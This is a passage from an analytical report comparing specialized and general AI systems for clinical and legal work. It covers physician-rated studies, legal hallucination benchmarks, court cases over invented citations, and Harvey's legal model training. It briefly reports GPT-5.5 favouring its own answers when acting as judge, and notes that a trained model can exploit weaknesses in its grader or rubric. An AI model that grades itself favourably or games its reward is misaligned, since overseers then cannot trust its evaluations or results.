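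For the second study, OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. Feng and colleagues are not affiliated with the company. They fixed the statistical plan in advance, and Feng analysed the results without knowing which system was which.

Recruitment is the weakest part of that study. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians between 16 and 21 June, starting four days after the NYU study came out. Only 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. Physicians who respond to an email from OpenEvidence may think better of the company, or be more interested in AI, than those who don't.

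Familiarity with the product seems to explain part of OpenEvidence's lead, but not all of it. Just over half of the participating physicians had OpenEvidence accounts, and they gave it an accuracy win difference of 33.8 points, compared with 22.6 from the others. The answers are public, so another group could have them rated again by physicians whom OpenEvidence did not recruit.

### Language models as judges of their own answers

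Feng and colleagues also had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 judge the same pairs of answers, again with the systems' names hidden. The three models generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but they ranked the other systems differently. GPT-5.5 strongly preferred its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical utility, where physicians had ranked it last.

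The study measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau. Four systems form six pairs. If a judge puts *s* of those pairs in the same order as the physicians and *d* in the opposite order, then, without ties:

tau = (*s* − *d*) / 6

A judge that matched the physicians on four pairs and reversed two would score 0.33. Averaged over the five dimensions, Gemini scored 0.467, Claude 0.267 and GPT-5.5 −0.200. Pooling the three judges' verdicts gave −0.067, so their combined ranking had almost no relation to the physicians'.

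Some of this disagreement is trivial. Physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equally on accuracy, so a judge that swaps their order lowers tau without being clearly wrong. GPT-5.5's preference for itself is more serious, because physicians rated it about 20 points below both.

This matters for the NYU study's HealthBench scores, which came from a panel of the same three models or their predecessors. Each model had only one vote in three and had to follow a rubric, which should limit self-preference. Self-preference seems unlikely to have created the 25-point gap between GPT-5.2 and OpenEvidence, though it may have widened it. The ratings on NYU's real questions don't have this problem, because they all came from people.

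### Later tests of clinical products

OpenEvidence has changed since both studies. In September 2026 it released three new models for US clinicians, and Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that another model, Darwin, had scored 100% on MedQA. That score is weak evidence of the product's reliability, because a model can only get a perfect score by repeating any errors in MedQA's official answers.

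*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a more informative test. Physicians in China wrote 1,536 questions and linked each medical criterion in the grading rubrics to a passage in a guideline or similar source. Each system's score was the share of rubric points it earned, and an answer with any listed safety-critical error earned none. All ten systems scored at least 97.5% on recalling guidelines, but the best score on applying evidence to a patient was far lower.

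OpenEvidence ranked seventh of ten, with 36.3%, on short scenarios that stated the clinical question. It ranked first, with 44.7%, on cases built from real laboratory reports, where the system had to identify the problem itself. Its overall score of 44.9% was second to the medical model Baichuan-M4 (56.3%) and almost the same as that of the general model Kimi K3 (44.6%).

OpenEvidence's change from seventh to first within one benchmark makes it more plausible that question type contributed to the disagreement between the two June studies. But the result doesn't settle whether OpenEvidence is better than the leading general models. Zhao and colleagues tested no Claude or Gemini model and did not give the general models retrieval. They also used Chinese-language material and mostly Chinese guidelines, and accessed OpenEvidence through its website.

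One of the NYU study's referees pointed out in the *Peer Review File* that a specialized model had very narrowly beaten the best general one in an earlier test on NOHARM, a benchmark for harmful medical recommendations.

Doctorina, a product for patients, allows a different kind of comparison because its developers disclose its components. It coordinates several general OpenAI models from 2025, including o3 and GPT-5, with software that manages the consultation. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 150 invented cases in Polish. Each system questioned a simulated patient, then gave a diagnosis and a plan. Physicians checked the diagnoses against reference answers and rated the plans, and the study converted those ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

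| Respondent | Correct main diagnosis | Plan for tests | Plan for treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0% | 89.4 | 83.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 86.4 | 82.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 90.3 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 70.7% | 80.5 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.7% | 72.1 | 62.9 |
| Eight physicians | 57.0% | 66.9 | 61.2 |

Doctorina's lead over Kimi K3 in diagnosis could be due to chance. Its plans were about as good as Claude Opus 5's in the main run, but its treatment plans scored 8.3 points lower than Claude's in a second run. Still, Doctorina is built on older general models and roughly matched the best newer ones, which suggests that the software around a model can make up for some of the model's weaknesses.

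The test favoured Doctorina in several ways. The general models' only instruction was to pretend to be a doctor and consult a patient, while Doctorina had detailed instructions for each stage. The model o3 played the patient and powered Doctorina's doctor. Reviewers judged Doctorina and the general models in separate rounds and could see which system had written each answer. Six of the nine authors work for Doctorina or helped to develop it. The team chose the main run from two eligible ones because it had fewer technical failures, which count as zeros in the scores.

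The eight doctors' 57% probably understates what they would achieve in a clinic, because each worked through 30 cases by text in a single session of about six hours, without reference materials.

A fairer test of the software would compare Doctorina running on Claude Opus 5 or Kimi K3 with the same model on its own. Nkansah and colleagues suggest varying the underlying models in this way but have not yet done it.

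## Legal research tools and invented case law

Lawyers, like doctors, usually choose between whole products. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States, and since late 2023 both have sold AI tools that answer questions from their own libraries. Lawyers had reason to want something safer than a chatbot. In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up, as Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

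LexisNexis advertised its legal research tool as providing "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero", but neither company published evidence for its claim.

### The Stanford study

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested those promises in *Hallucination-Free?*, which a law journal published in 2025. The team, mostly at Stanford, wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them in advance so that nobody could accuse it of picking ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam courses, and 70 were about law that varies between courts or had recently changed. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

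The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded. An answer was incorrect if it contained any false information, and misgrounded if it was correct but cited a source that did not support it. For example, an answer that correctly said the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage would be misgrounded if it cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

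| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The table's last column is derived from the other three. GPT-4, which had no documents to consult, hallucinated on 43% of the questions. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) takes this figure from the study's chart.

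Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated as rarely as Lexis+ AI only because it gave so few complete answers. Magesh and colleagues found that when Ask Practical Law AI and the Westlaw tool did answer, they were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. Only Lexis+ AI combined a low hallucination rate with a high share of useful answers.

The graders counted a whole answer as a hallucination if it contained even one false statement. This counted against the Westlaw tool, whose answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. The questions were also deliberately hard. Magesh and colleagues say that their rates are not estimates for the questions lawyers ordinarily ask, and that they were testing the vendors' claim that retrieval had solved the problem.

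### Real cases cited for things they don't say

Many of the errors involved real cases. In *Robers v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that handing collateral to a lender does not count as returning part of a fraudulent loan, but the Westlaw tool gave the opposite holding. It also described the Nebraska Supreme Court as having reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. When the team asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it returned a real case that another judge had decided.

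A lawyer can discover an invented case by looking it up, but to find out that a real case doesn't support an argument, the lawyer has to read it, and perhaps later cases that overruled it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore proposes checking whether each cited authority supports the claim for the right jurisdiction, date and stage of the proceedings. A test that only checked whether citations exist would miss most of these errors.

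Magesh and colleagues compared the wrong answers with the documents each tool had retrieved. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of the Westlaw tool's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% and 61%. The Westlaw tool often found relevant documents but misread them, for instance by presenting a party's argument as the court's ruling. A better language model might fix such errors, but a larger library would not.

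### The vendors' responses and the added product

The first version of the study, whose summary infoDOCKET (2024) posted on 23 May 2024, tested Ask Practical Law AI but not AI-Assisted Research. Ask Practical Law AI draws only on guidance articles by Thomson Reuters' in-house lawyers, while AI-Assisted Research searches cases and statutes. Because lawyers can reach both through Westlaw, readers could easily have thought the result applied to AI-Assisted Research.

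Thomson Reuters turned down three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research, then granted it after the first results came out. The Stanford team ran the same questions on the tool within days. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, the team's own summary, added the results on 30 May. AI-Assisted Research hallucinated about twice as often as the tool the team had already tested.

LexisNexis released a second version of Lexis+ AI after Magesh and colleagues had finished testing the first. The company also said "our promise is not perfection" and claimed only that its linked citations were free of hallucinations. A link to any real document would meet that definition. The researchers replied that a tool could then cite *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer and still be "hallucination-free".

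LexisNexis's objection about the product version was reasonable, and it is stronger now. The rates of 17% to 33% describe products from spring 2024, yet UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still reports them in the present tense.

### What the comparison with GPT-4 measures

The Stanford study compared tools that could look up legal sources with a model that could not. The Westlaw tool appears to run on GPT-4, so that comparison comes close to testing one general model with and without a legal database. The study can't show whether training the model itself for law, as Harvey and Thomson Reuters have done, makes it more reliable.

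GPT-4's instructions may have made the gap between it and the legal tools look larger. The researchers told it to cite case law and to "not hedge unless absolutely necessary". This made its answers easier to compare with those of the legal tools, but it also discouraged "I don't know" as an answer.

Some writers make the gap look even larger by combining studies. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) compares the legal tools' hallucination rates of 17% to 33% with a rate of at least 58% for general models, but the 58% comes from an earlier study with different questions. On the questions the legal tools also answered, GPT-4's rate was 43%.

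A randomized trial of 127 law students by Schwarcz and colleagues, which LLRX summarizes, has the same limitation. Students who used Vincent AI, a legal tool with retrieval, made about as many hallucination-type errors on legal tasks as students who used no AI. Those who used OpenAI's o1-preview without retrieval produced better analysis but introduced hallucinations. The trial supports giving a model legal documents, and its no-AI group shows that people also get citations wrong.

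Retrieval matters most when the law has changed. OpenAI's o3 applied the *Chevron* doctrine in a law school exam, which the Supreme Court had overruled in June 2024, the month after the model's knowledge cutoff. A search could have found the ruling. But a tool with access to current documents can still get the law wrong. In a trial run before the Stanford study, Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current, nearly two years after the Supreme Court had abandoned it.

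### Legal tools against ChatGPT with web search

By 2025, general chatbots could search too. That July, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested ChatGPT and three legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) on 200 US legal research questions. Large law firms supplied the questions and reference answers. Lawyers from one US firm answered the same questions, using any research tools except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it.

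The overall score was weighted 50% for accuracy, 40% for authoritativeness (whether the answer cited relevant and valid sources) and 10% for appropriateness (whether it was clear enough to send to a client). The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%.

ChatGPT scored 80% on accuracy, about the same as the three legal tools, which ranged from 78% to 81%. The lawyers scored 71%, according to LawNext. On authoritativeness, the legal tools averaged 76% and ChatGPT scored 70%. All four products beat the lawyers on appropriateness, and Counsel Stack, one of the legal tools, scored highest on all three criteria.

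The six-point lead on authoritativeness added about 2.4 points to the overall score (0.4 × 6), which accounts for most of the legal tools' small advantage. This lead doesn't show that ChatGPT invented more cases, because the graders also took marks off for weak sources. For example, when asked which states require hospitals to use a standard form for financial assistance, ChatGPT correctly named two states but cited an article instead of the laws. Vals AI did not report how many citations were invented.

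The accuracy score doesn't translate directly into an error rate, because graders gave each answer from 0 to 3 points. A score of 80% could mean that 20% of answers were flawed, if each flawed answer got 0, or that 60% were, if each got 2. LLRX interprets scores of 78% to 81% as errors in roughly one response in five.

ChatGPT often answered from memory when it could not find the right documents, which is more worrying for reliability. It reported such a failure on eight questions, and the graders sometimes gave partial marks for the answers from memory. Such an answer may rest on an invented case, although a lawyer might welcome it as a starting point if it is labelled as a guess. Midpage also failed to find documents for eight questions and Alexi for two. Because of technical faults, Counsel Stack gave no answer to four questions and Midpage gave none to three.

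The lawyers' lower score is weaker evidence than it looks, because they wrote short answers and the rubric rewarded detail. They also did better than every AI product on questions that depended on context. For example, they recognized that a question about a "sponsor" selling through an unlicensed "broker" was about securities and got full marks, while some of the AI products took it to be about real estate.

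### Who was missing

The study did not include the products that most US lawyers use, because Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part. Vals AI lets any vendor withdraw before publication, and vLex withdrew Vincent AI. It told LawNext that the benchmark was not designed for enterprise tools. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* reports that at least one big vendor took part and then withheld its results, which may refer to vLex.

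A vendor with a poor score has more reason to withdraw than one with a good score, so the published results may overstate how well legal tools perform as a group. Vals AI also had a customer relationship with at least one participant, which could bias the results, but the blind grading should limit this.

The tests left out an important task, preparing research for a court filing. Tara Waters, a consultant who works with Vals AI, told Artificial Lawyer that this is where public chatbots have caused the big problems. ChatGPT's 80% therefore doesn't show that its citations are safe to file.

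The report mainly compared legal databases with the open web and, like the Stanford study, didn't isolate the effect of specialized weights. Vals AI describes Alexi's product as trained on case law and says Counsel Stack offers specialized models, but it tested neither product against the same software running on a general model.

### Newer evidence on general models

Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), last updated on 5 November, tests AI agents on the sort of research that a junior lawyer does, using tools for searching case law, searching the web and retrieving documents. A typical task requires several steps, such as finding the relevant statutes and cases and applying them to a set of facts. Because the benchmark supplies the tools, differences in scores should reflect the model more than a vendor's library. This makes the benchmark more useful for choosing a model to build a legal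 product on than for choosing which product a law firm should buy.

Models have improved less steadily at citations than on most benchmarks. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. OpenAI has released several stronger models since, so these results don't describe its current ones, but they are a reason to test citations separately instead of assuming that a more capable model invents fewer.

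### Court cases over invented citations

Errors also come to light when a judge or an opposing lawyer can't find a cited case. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists court decisions from around the world in which somebody relied on material that AI had made up. The list held 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to an analysis by Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

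People representing themselves account for 885 of the US cases and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' cases rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Not all of these cases ended in punishment, since the list includes warnings and orders to explain.

Most court decisions don't identify the AI tool, though a case can name more than one. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* reviewed the listed cases against US lawyers up to October 2025, and Vaquill counted the same list a year later.

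| US cases involving lawyers | Pfefferkorn, October 2025 | Vaquill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 114 | 587 |
| Cases that name a tool | 34 | 117 |
| ChatGPT | 18 | about 57 |
| Claude | 5 | 14 |
| Copilot | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini | 3 | 5 |
| Tools sold to lawyers | at least 10 | about 30 to 40 |

ChatGPT is the most common tool in both counts, but products sold to lawyers appear in roughly three in ten of the cases that name a tool. In April 2026 Charlotin recorded a New York case with seven invented decisions, where the tool named was from LexisNexis. The same month, in *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' assistant. The appeals court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

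These records show that lawyers who pay for legal tools still file bad citations. They are weaker evidence that the tools produced those citations, because a lawyer in trouble may have used several products or may blame the most reputable one available.

People sometimes rely on AI output without having chosen to use an AI tool. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor in England had cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI answer generated during an internet search, according to the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026).

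### Why the counts are not error rates

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) observes that the reported incidents come largely from consumer models and not from commercial legal platforms. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that the legal platforms are safer. The number of recorded cases for a tool depends on four things:

recorded cases = *F* × *e* × *d* × *n*

Here *F* is the number of court filings that people prepared with the tool, and *e* is the share that still contained a bad citation when filed. Of those, *d* is the share that a court noticed and discussed in a decision, and *n* is the share of those decisions that named the tool. The database gives only the product of these four numbers.

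ChatGPT has 57 recorded cases, about 1.6 times as many as the legal tools if they have 35, the middle of Vaquill's range. If *d* and *n* were the same for both, and lawyers had prepared 1.6 times as many filings with ChatGPT, the error rates would be equal. With five times as many filings, ChatGPT's error rate would be about a third of the legal tools' rate. Nobody knows the real ratio of filings, but Hicks cites an industry survey in which most legal professionals said they used general-purpose AI at work.

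*d* probably differs between the two as well. A court can easily spot a case that doesn't exist but may never notice a real case cited for the wrong point, which was a common error among the legal tools in the Stanford study. The lawyers also differ. Pfefferkorn found that about 90% of the firms involved were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. Such firms may have less money for legal databases and fewer colleagues to check a brief, so part of ChatGPT's higher count may reflect who uses it.

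The growth in cases is equally hard to interpret, because it could mean that more filings contain bad citations, that judges and opponents have started checking, or that more lawyers use AI. AI use has risen. Hicks cites a survey of law firms' summer associates in which 96% used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

Court records could supply some of the missing information. By May 2024, more than 25 federal judges had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI. Counting the disclosures in those courts and checking the citations in a random sample of the filings would give a first estimate of *F* and *e* for each kind of tool.

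## Models trained for law: Harvey and Thomson Reuters

Neither the Stanford study nor the Vals AI one isolated the effect of training a model's weights for law. Academics tried such training early. In 2024 Colombo and colleagues released SaulLM-7B, which they made by further training a small general model from Mistral on about 30 billion tokens of legal text. Companies have since spent far more on such training, especially Thomson Reuters and Harvey, which sells AI software to large law firms. Harvey trained a legal model in 2024, moved towards general models in 2025, and went back to training its own in 2026.

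### The case-law model of 2024

Harvey first tried cheaper methods, fine-tuning general models through public interfaces and giving them retrieved documents. Its co-founder Winston Weinberg, a former litigator, said that retrieval could answer simple questions but was little use to a lawyer looking for cases to support an argument. So Harvey asked OpenAI for a custom version of GPT-4. According to OpenAI's project page, *Harvey*, the two companies started with Delaware case law and then added case law from the rest of the United States, the equivalent of 10 billion tokens in all.

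Harvey then showed lawyers from ten of the largest law firms side-by-side answers from the custom model and GPT-4. The lawyers preferred the custom model 97% of the time. Weinberg also said that the model did not make up cases and that the case cited for each sentence supported it.

The 97% is strong evidence that lawyers liked the answers, but much weaker evidence about fabrication. According to Weinberg, they usually preferred the custom model because its answer was longer and more complete. OpenAI also reports an "83% increase in factual responses" but doesn't give the starting rate, so the rise could be from 10% to 18% or from 50% to 92%. The page also omits the number of questions and whether GPT-4 could look up cases. OpenAI built both models and is an investor in Harvey, as The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here* points out.

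### How general models overtook Harvey's system

In August 2024 Harvey published a test of its own, which it described in Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024). Harvey's lawyers modelled the tasks on time entries, the records of work for which law firms bill their clients, and wrote a rubric for each one. A system's score on a task is:

answer score = (points earned − points deducted) / points available

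Graders deduct points for hallucinations and for other faults, such as the wrong tone or irrelevant material. On a 20-point task, an answer that earns 17 points and loses 2 for an invented fact scores 75%, the same as a less complete answer that earns 15 with no deductions. The answer score therefore measures how much useful work a system does, but readers can't tell from it how often the system invents facts.

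Harvey's own system scored 74%, ahead of all the general models. The gap was wider on a second measure, the share of correct statements that a system supported with an accurate source. Most general models gave few sources unless asked. When Harvey's staff wrote prompts that required sources, the models kept inventing quotations or page numbers, and their answers got worse.

Harvey's specialized system led on answers for less than a year. In May, Harvey (2025) reported that seven models outperformed the system it had originally tested, including three not made by OpenAI. Harvey added models from Anthropic and Google to its product and began sending each request to the model that suited it best. Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reported that general models scored about 60% in 2024 and that their successors scored about 90% by February 2026. GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 thus scored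 about 16 points higher than Harvey's specialized system had.

The BigLaw Bench results are weak evidence against the case-law model because the benchmark included little of the case-law research that model was built for. Such research made up 8.5% of the main litigation tasks, and Harvey did not say whether the system that scored 74% used the case-law model. Harvey had also put the seven 2025 models into its own software and tuned them for it, so their results reflect both better models and Harvey's engineering.

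Part of the rise to 90% may also come from general models being trained on legal work. In *Building Frontier AI at the Application Layer*, Harvey's other co-founder, Pereyra, says that Harvey shares data with the large AI laboratories to help them improve their models. A general model that scores well on Harvey's tasks may have learned from similar tasks.

### Why Harvey started training again

Pereyra explains that post-training used to be a poor investment because general models improved so fast that the next one soon matched whatever a specialist had added. He thinks this changed when companies began to release the weights of very strong models. Harvey can now start from a model close to the frontier and train it for legal work alone. Running its own model could also cost Harvey less than paying OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each time its product calls one of theirs.

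Harvey also needed a harder test than BigLaw Bench. In May 2026 it released the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), with more than 1,200 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice and over 75,000 rubric criteria. Mercor's *Harvey LAB* gives the total as 1,749 tasks after an extension to in-house contract work. In each task, an AI agent gets a client's file and must produce the finished work, such as a memo or a marked-up contract. Harvey launched LAB without a leaderboard, as LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) noted, but outside companies have since published results.

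The main score is the all-pass rate, the share of tasks on which a model meets every criterion. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a revised leaderboard from 30 October, Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria but fully passed only 27.1% of the tasks. With about 62 criteria per task, it missed two or three per task on average. If those misses were spread at random, it would have passed only about 10% of the tasks (0.963⁶² ≈ 0.10), so they must be concentrated in some tasks. A partner at a law firm would still have to check every document, because she couldn't tell from the score which ones were complete.

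In LAB, the agent works from the client's file with no internet access, so the benchmark mainly measures whether it finds and uses what is in the documents. An agent that does this well could still invent a precedent when asked for one, as happened in the court cases over invented citations.

### How Harvey trained Tenet

Harvey announced its model Tenet on 20 August, according to Legaltech News' *Harvey Introduces Tenet, Its First Post-Trained AI Model for Legal* (2026). The base model is Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model. Harvey describes the training in its *Tenet Research Preview*.

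The training data consisted of about 1,750 practice assignments that resemble LAB tasks. Each had an instruction of around 50 words written like a partner's request to a junior lawyer, a client file that mixed important and unimportant documents, and a rubric with an average of 50 pass-or-fail criteria. Harvey combined public legal material, synthetic files and work by human experts. It used no customer data, because its clients' documents are privileged.

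Pereyra describes how Harvey's lawyers make a realistic file for a company takeover. They first decide which problems to plant, such as a missing contract or two contracts that contradict each other, and then use a model to generate documents around them. Because the lawyers know in advance which problems a good memo should mention, the training has something like the answer checks that worked for chemistry and mathematics, except that a language model still has to judge whether the memo mentions them.

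During training, the model searched the file, read documents, drafted its work and saved the result. One attempt could take more than 1,000 steps. Kimi 2.6, an older model from the same family, then graded the work. The reward was based on the share of rubric criteria met and the number of underlying legal issues solved, with a bonus for perfect work and a small term favouring shorter documents.

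The model made eight separate attempts at each assignment, and the training method, group-sequence policy optimization, compared them with one another. In its usual form, the comparison is:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the eight attempts average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05. An attempt that scores 0.90 has an advantage of +2, and one that scores 0.75 has an advantage of −1. The procedure adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to work as it did in the attempt that scored 0.90 and less likely to work as it did in the one that scored 0.75. If all eight attempts score the same, the model learns nothing from that assignment. If they score almost the same, small grading errors decide which attempt looks better, so Harvey had near-ties graded again.

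Harvey trained Kimi K3 with low-rank adaptation, as FinLoRA did, instead of retraining all of the model's weights. Harvey's training run was much larger than FinLoRA's, using about 150 graphics processors for two months.

This reward teaches the model to leave nothing out, but a false statement lowers the reward only if a criterion covers it. Unlike Lean, a rubric can't catch a mistake that nobody foresaw. Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent with Applied Compute*, which describes an earlier experiment, warns that a capable model can exploit weaknesses in the grader, the rubric or the harness. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the standard LAB test, however, so a model that had only learned to get high scores from Kimi 2.6 should gain less there.

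### How much the training added, and how much the harness did

Most of the scores below come from Fireworks AI, which trained Tenet with Harvey. The scores for PRBench, a test of professional reasoning, come from Harvey.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Tenet | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Agent Benchmark, all-pass rate | 10.8% | 19.7% | +8.9 |
| LAB Contracts, all-pass rate | 9.3% | 11.3% | +2.0 |
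| APEX Agents, corporate law | 58.8% | 74.0% | +15.2 |
| Redline Bench, contract negotiation | 49.3% | 55.5% | +6.2 |
| PRBench, hard questions | 36.0% | 36.8% | +0.8 |

Tenet passed almost twice as many LAB tasks as Kimi K3 at nearly the same cost, $5.92 per task compared with $5.62. Its scores on tests of textbook legal knowledge did not fall, but they did not rise much either. The training seems to have improved how the model works through a file more than what it knows about law.

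The largest and most misleading gain in the table is the 15.2 points on APEX Agents, a benchmark from Mercor, which supplies expert-made training data. Kimi K3's published score of 58.8% came from Mercor's harness (the software around the model), while Tenet ran in Harvey's. When Harvey used its own harness to run Kimi K3 without the additional training, the score rose to 67.5%. The change of harness therefore accounts for 8.7 of the 15.2 points, and the training accounts for the other 6.5.

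Harvey's harness raised Claude Fable 5's score by 7.7 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 4.2. Harvey compared Tenet's score in this harness with the other models' published scores, which helps Tenet against Fable 5 and hurts it against GPT-5.6 Sol. Harvey discloses all of this in its report's appendix. Mercor also supplied some of Tenet's training data, so the benchmark's tasks may resemble that data, although Harvey says the tasks were new to the model.

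Redline Bench gives a cleaner estimate because it comes from Crosby, another legal AI company, and Harvey ran Tenet in Crosby's standard harness. Tenet gained 6.2 points, close to its 6.5-point gain on APEX Agents after subtracting the effect of Harvey's harness.

The comparison on LAB itself was uneven. Harvey wrote the benchmark, designed Tenet's training tasks to resemble it and ran Tenet itself, but took Kimi K3's score from Vals AI. Harvey also gave Tenet an extra tool for declaring a task finished. Vals AI later gave every model the same tool and made other fixes to the harness, and Harvey removed 17 criteria that no model could have met. After these changes, Kimi K3 scored 12.9%, about two points more than before. Vals AI warns against comparing the two versions, but the small rise suggests that most of Tenet's nine-point gain came from training.

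Chance is a bigger worry, because the private part of LAB that companies use for scoring has only 120 tasks, so nine points is about 11 tasks. If Tenet and Kimi K3 had each done a different set of 120 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.6 points, and the gain would fall just short of the usual threshold for significance. But they did the same tasks, which normally makes a comparison more precise. The two-point gain on LAB Contracts is only one task out of 50 and could easily be luck.

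The LAB gain is less likely to be luck because training also improved other base models. In June, Applied Compute's *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* (2026) reported that training GLM-5.1, another open-weight Chinese model, raised the share of LAB criteria it met from 85.3% to 91.3%, putting it ahead of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Fireworks AI's *Open Source Agents Frontier Advisors* reports a smaller gain from reinforcement learning on an older Kimi model, whose average score rose from 0.863 to 0.886. Harvey was a partner in both projects, so neither result is independent.

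### Tenet against the best general models

Harvey reported that Tenet placed second on LAB. The leader at the time was Meta's general model Muse Spark 1.1 with 20.0%, according to gmagazine, a little-known website that checked Harvey's claims against public leaderboards. Tenet trailed by 0.3 points, less than one task is worth, so it was effectively level with the best general model.

The top scores then rose quickly. On the revised leaderboard of 30 October, Gemini 4 Argon scored 27.1% and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 25.0%. Tenet isn't on that leaderboard, and its 19.7% comes from the older version of the test, so its place among these models is unknown.

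Lower down the same leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 9.2% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra 7.1%. Both passed fewer than Kimi K3 without legal training, which is much cheaper to run. GPT-6 Astra is one of the strongest models in mathematics, so its low score can hardly be due to poor reasoning. It may write shorter documents or handle the required file formats differently, and so miss one or two criteria in most tasks. Whatever the reason, a law firm can't assume that the model with the best general reputation will produce the most complete work.

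Harvey has already moved to a newer base model. In October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time, built for coding and agent work. In November, Harvey said that a version of this model with further post-training had passed more than 30% of LAB tasks, according to 何 (2026) in *Harvey AI評測新突破 法律代理測試通過率首度衝破三成*. If Harvey tested it under the same conditions as Vals AI, the legal training added at least five points to the 25.0% that Muse Spark Open scored without it. The report gives no details of the test, and five points is only six tasks. The result is the highest LAB score so far, though the model still missed something in nearly 70% of the tasks.

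### Training for citations and large document sets

Harvey's most direct evidence on reliability comes from a different model, a version of the open-weight GLM-5.2 that it trained with Applied Compute for its Review Table feature. Review Table answers the same questions about each of up to 10,000 documents and fills in a table with the answers and their sources. The training rewarded concise answers with precise citations.

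Harvey reports that the trained model scored 3.6 points higher than the strongest competitor on answer quality and 12.1 points higher on citation quality, at about a tenth of the cost per answer. The model also learned to abstain when a question did not apply to a document, and to cite the passage that supported an answer without adding extra citations. The training directly rewarded these behaviors, which the Stanford team found lacking in legal research tools.

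Harvey credits the gain to training the model inside the same software that customers use. The other models had not been trained in that software, so the 12.1 points may not carry over to other software. The test covers citations to documents the model was given, so it doesn't show whether the model would invent a court case.

On very large document sets, training made more difference than the harness. In one of Harvey's tests, an agent has to find the risks in a company's files before a takeover, and the files can run to 80 million tokens. None of the ordinary models and agents met more than 43.8% of the criteria. Harvey then tried a harness in which a main agent divides the files among sub-agents, each with its own working memory. In this harness, GLM-5.2 met 46.1% of the criteria before additional training and 60.1% after. The harness allowed the untrained model to delegate, but it delegated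 too little of the reading, so much of the material went unread.

Harvey also tested whether a model could store a law firm's own knowledge in its weights. With the start-up Engram, it gave a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model about 100 million tokens of invented client files. The model stored some of this in its weights and the rest in structured notes. It then answered questions about the firm's past work about as well as leading general models, while using 58% fewer tokens and costing 90% less per query. This somewhat supports the old argument that private data is a reason to train a model, at least where cost matters. But using the notes is a form of retrieval, and a general model might have benefited from them too.

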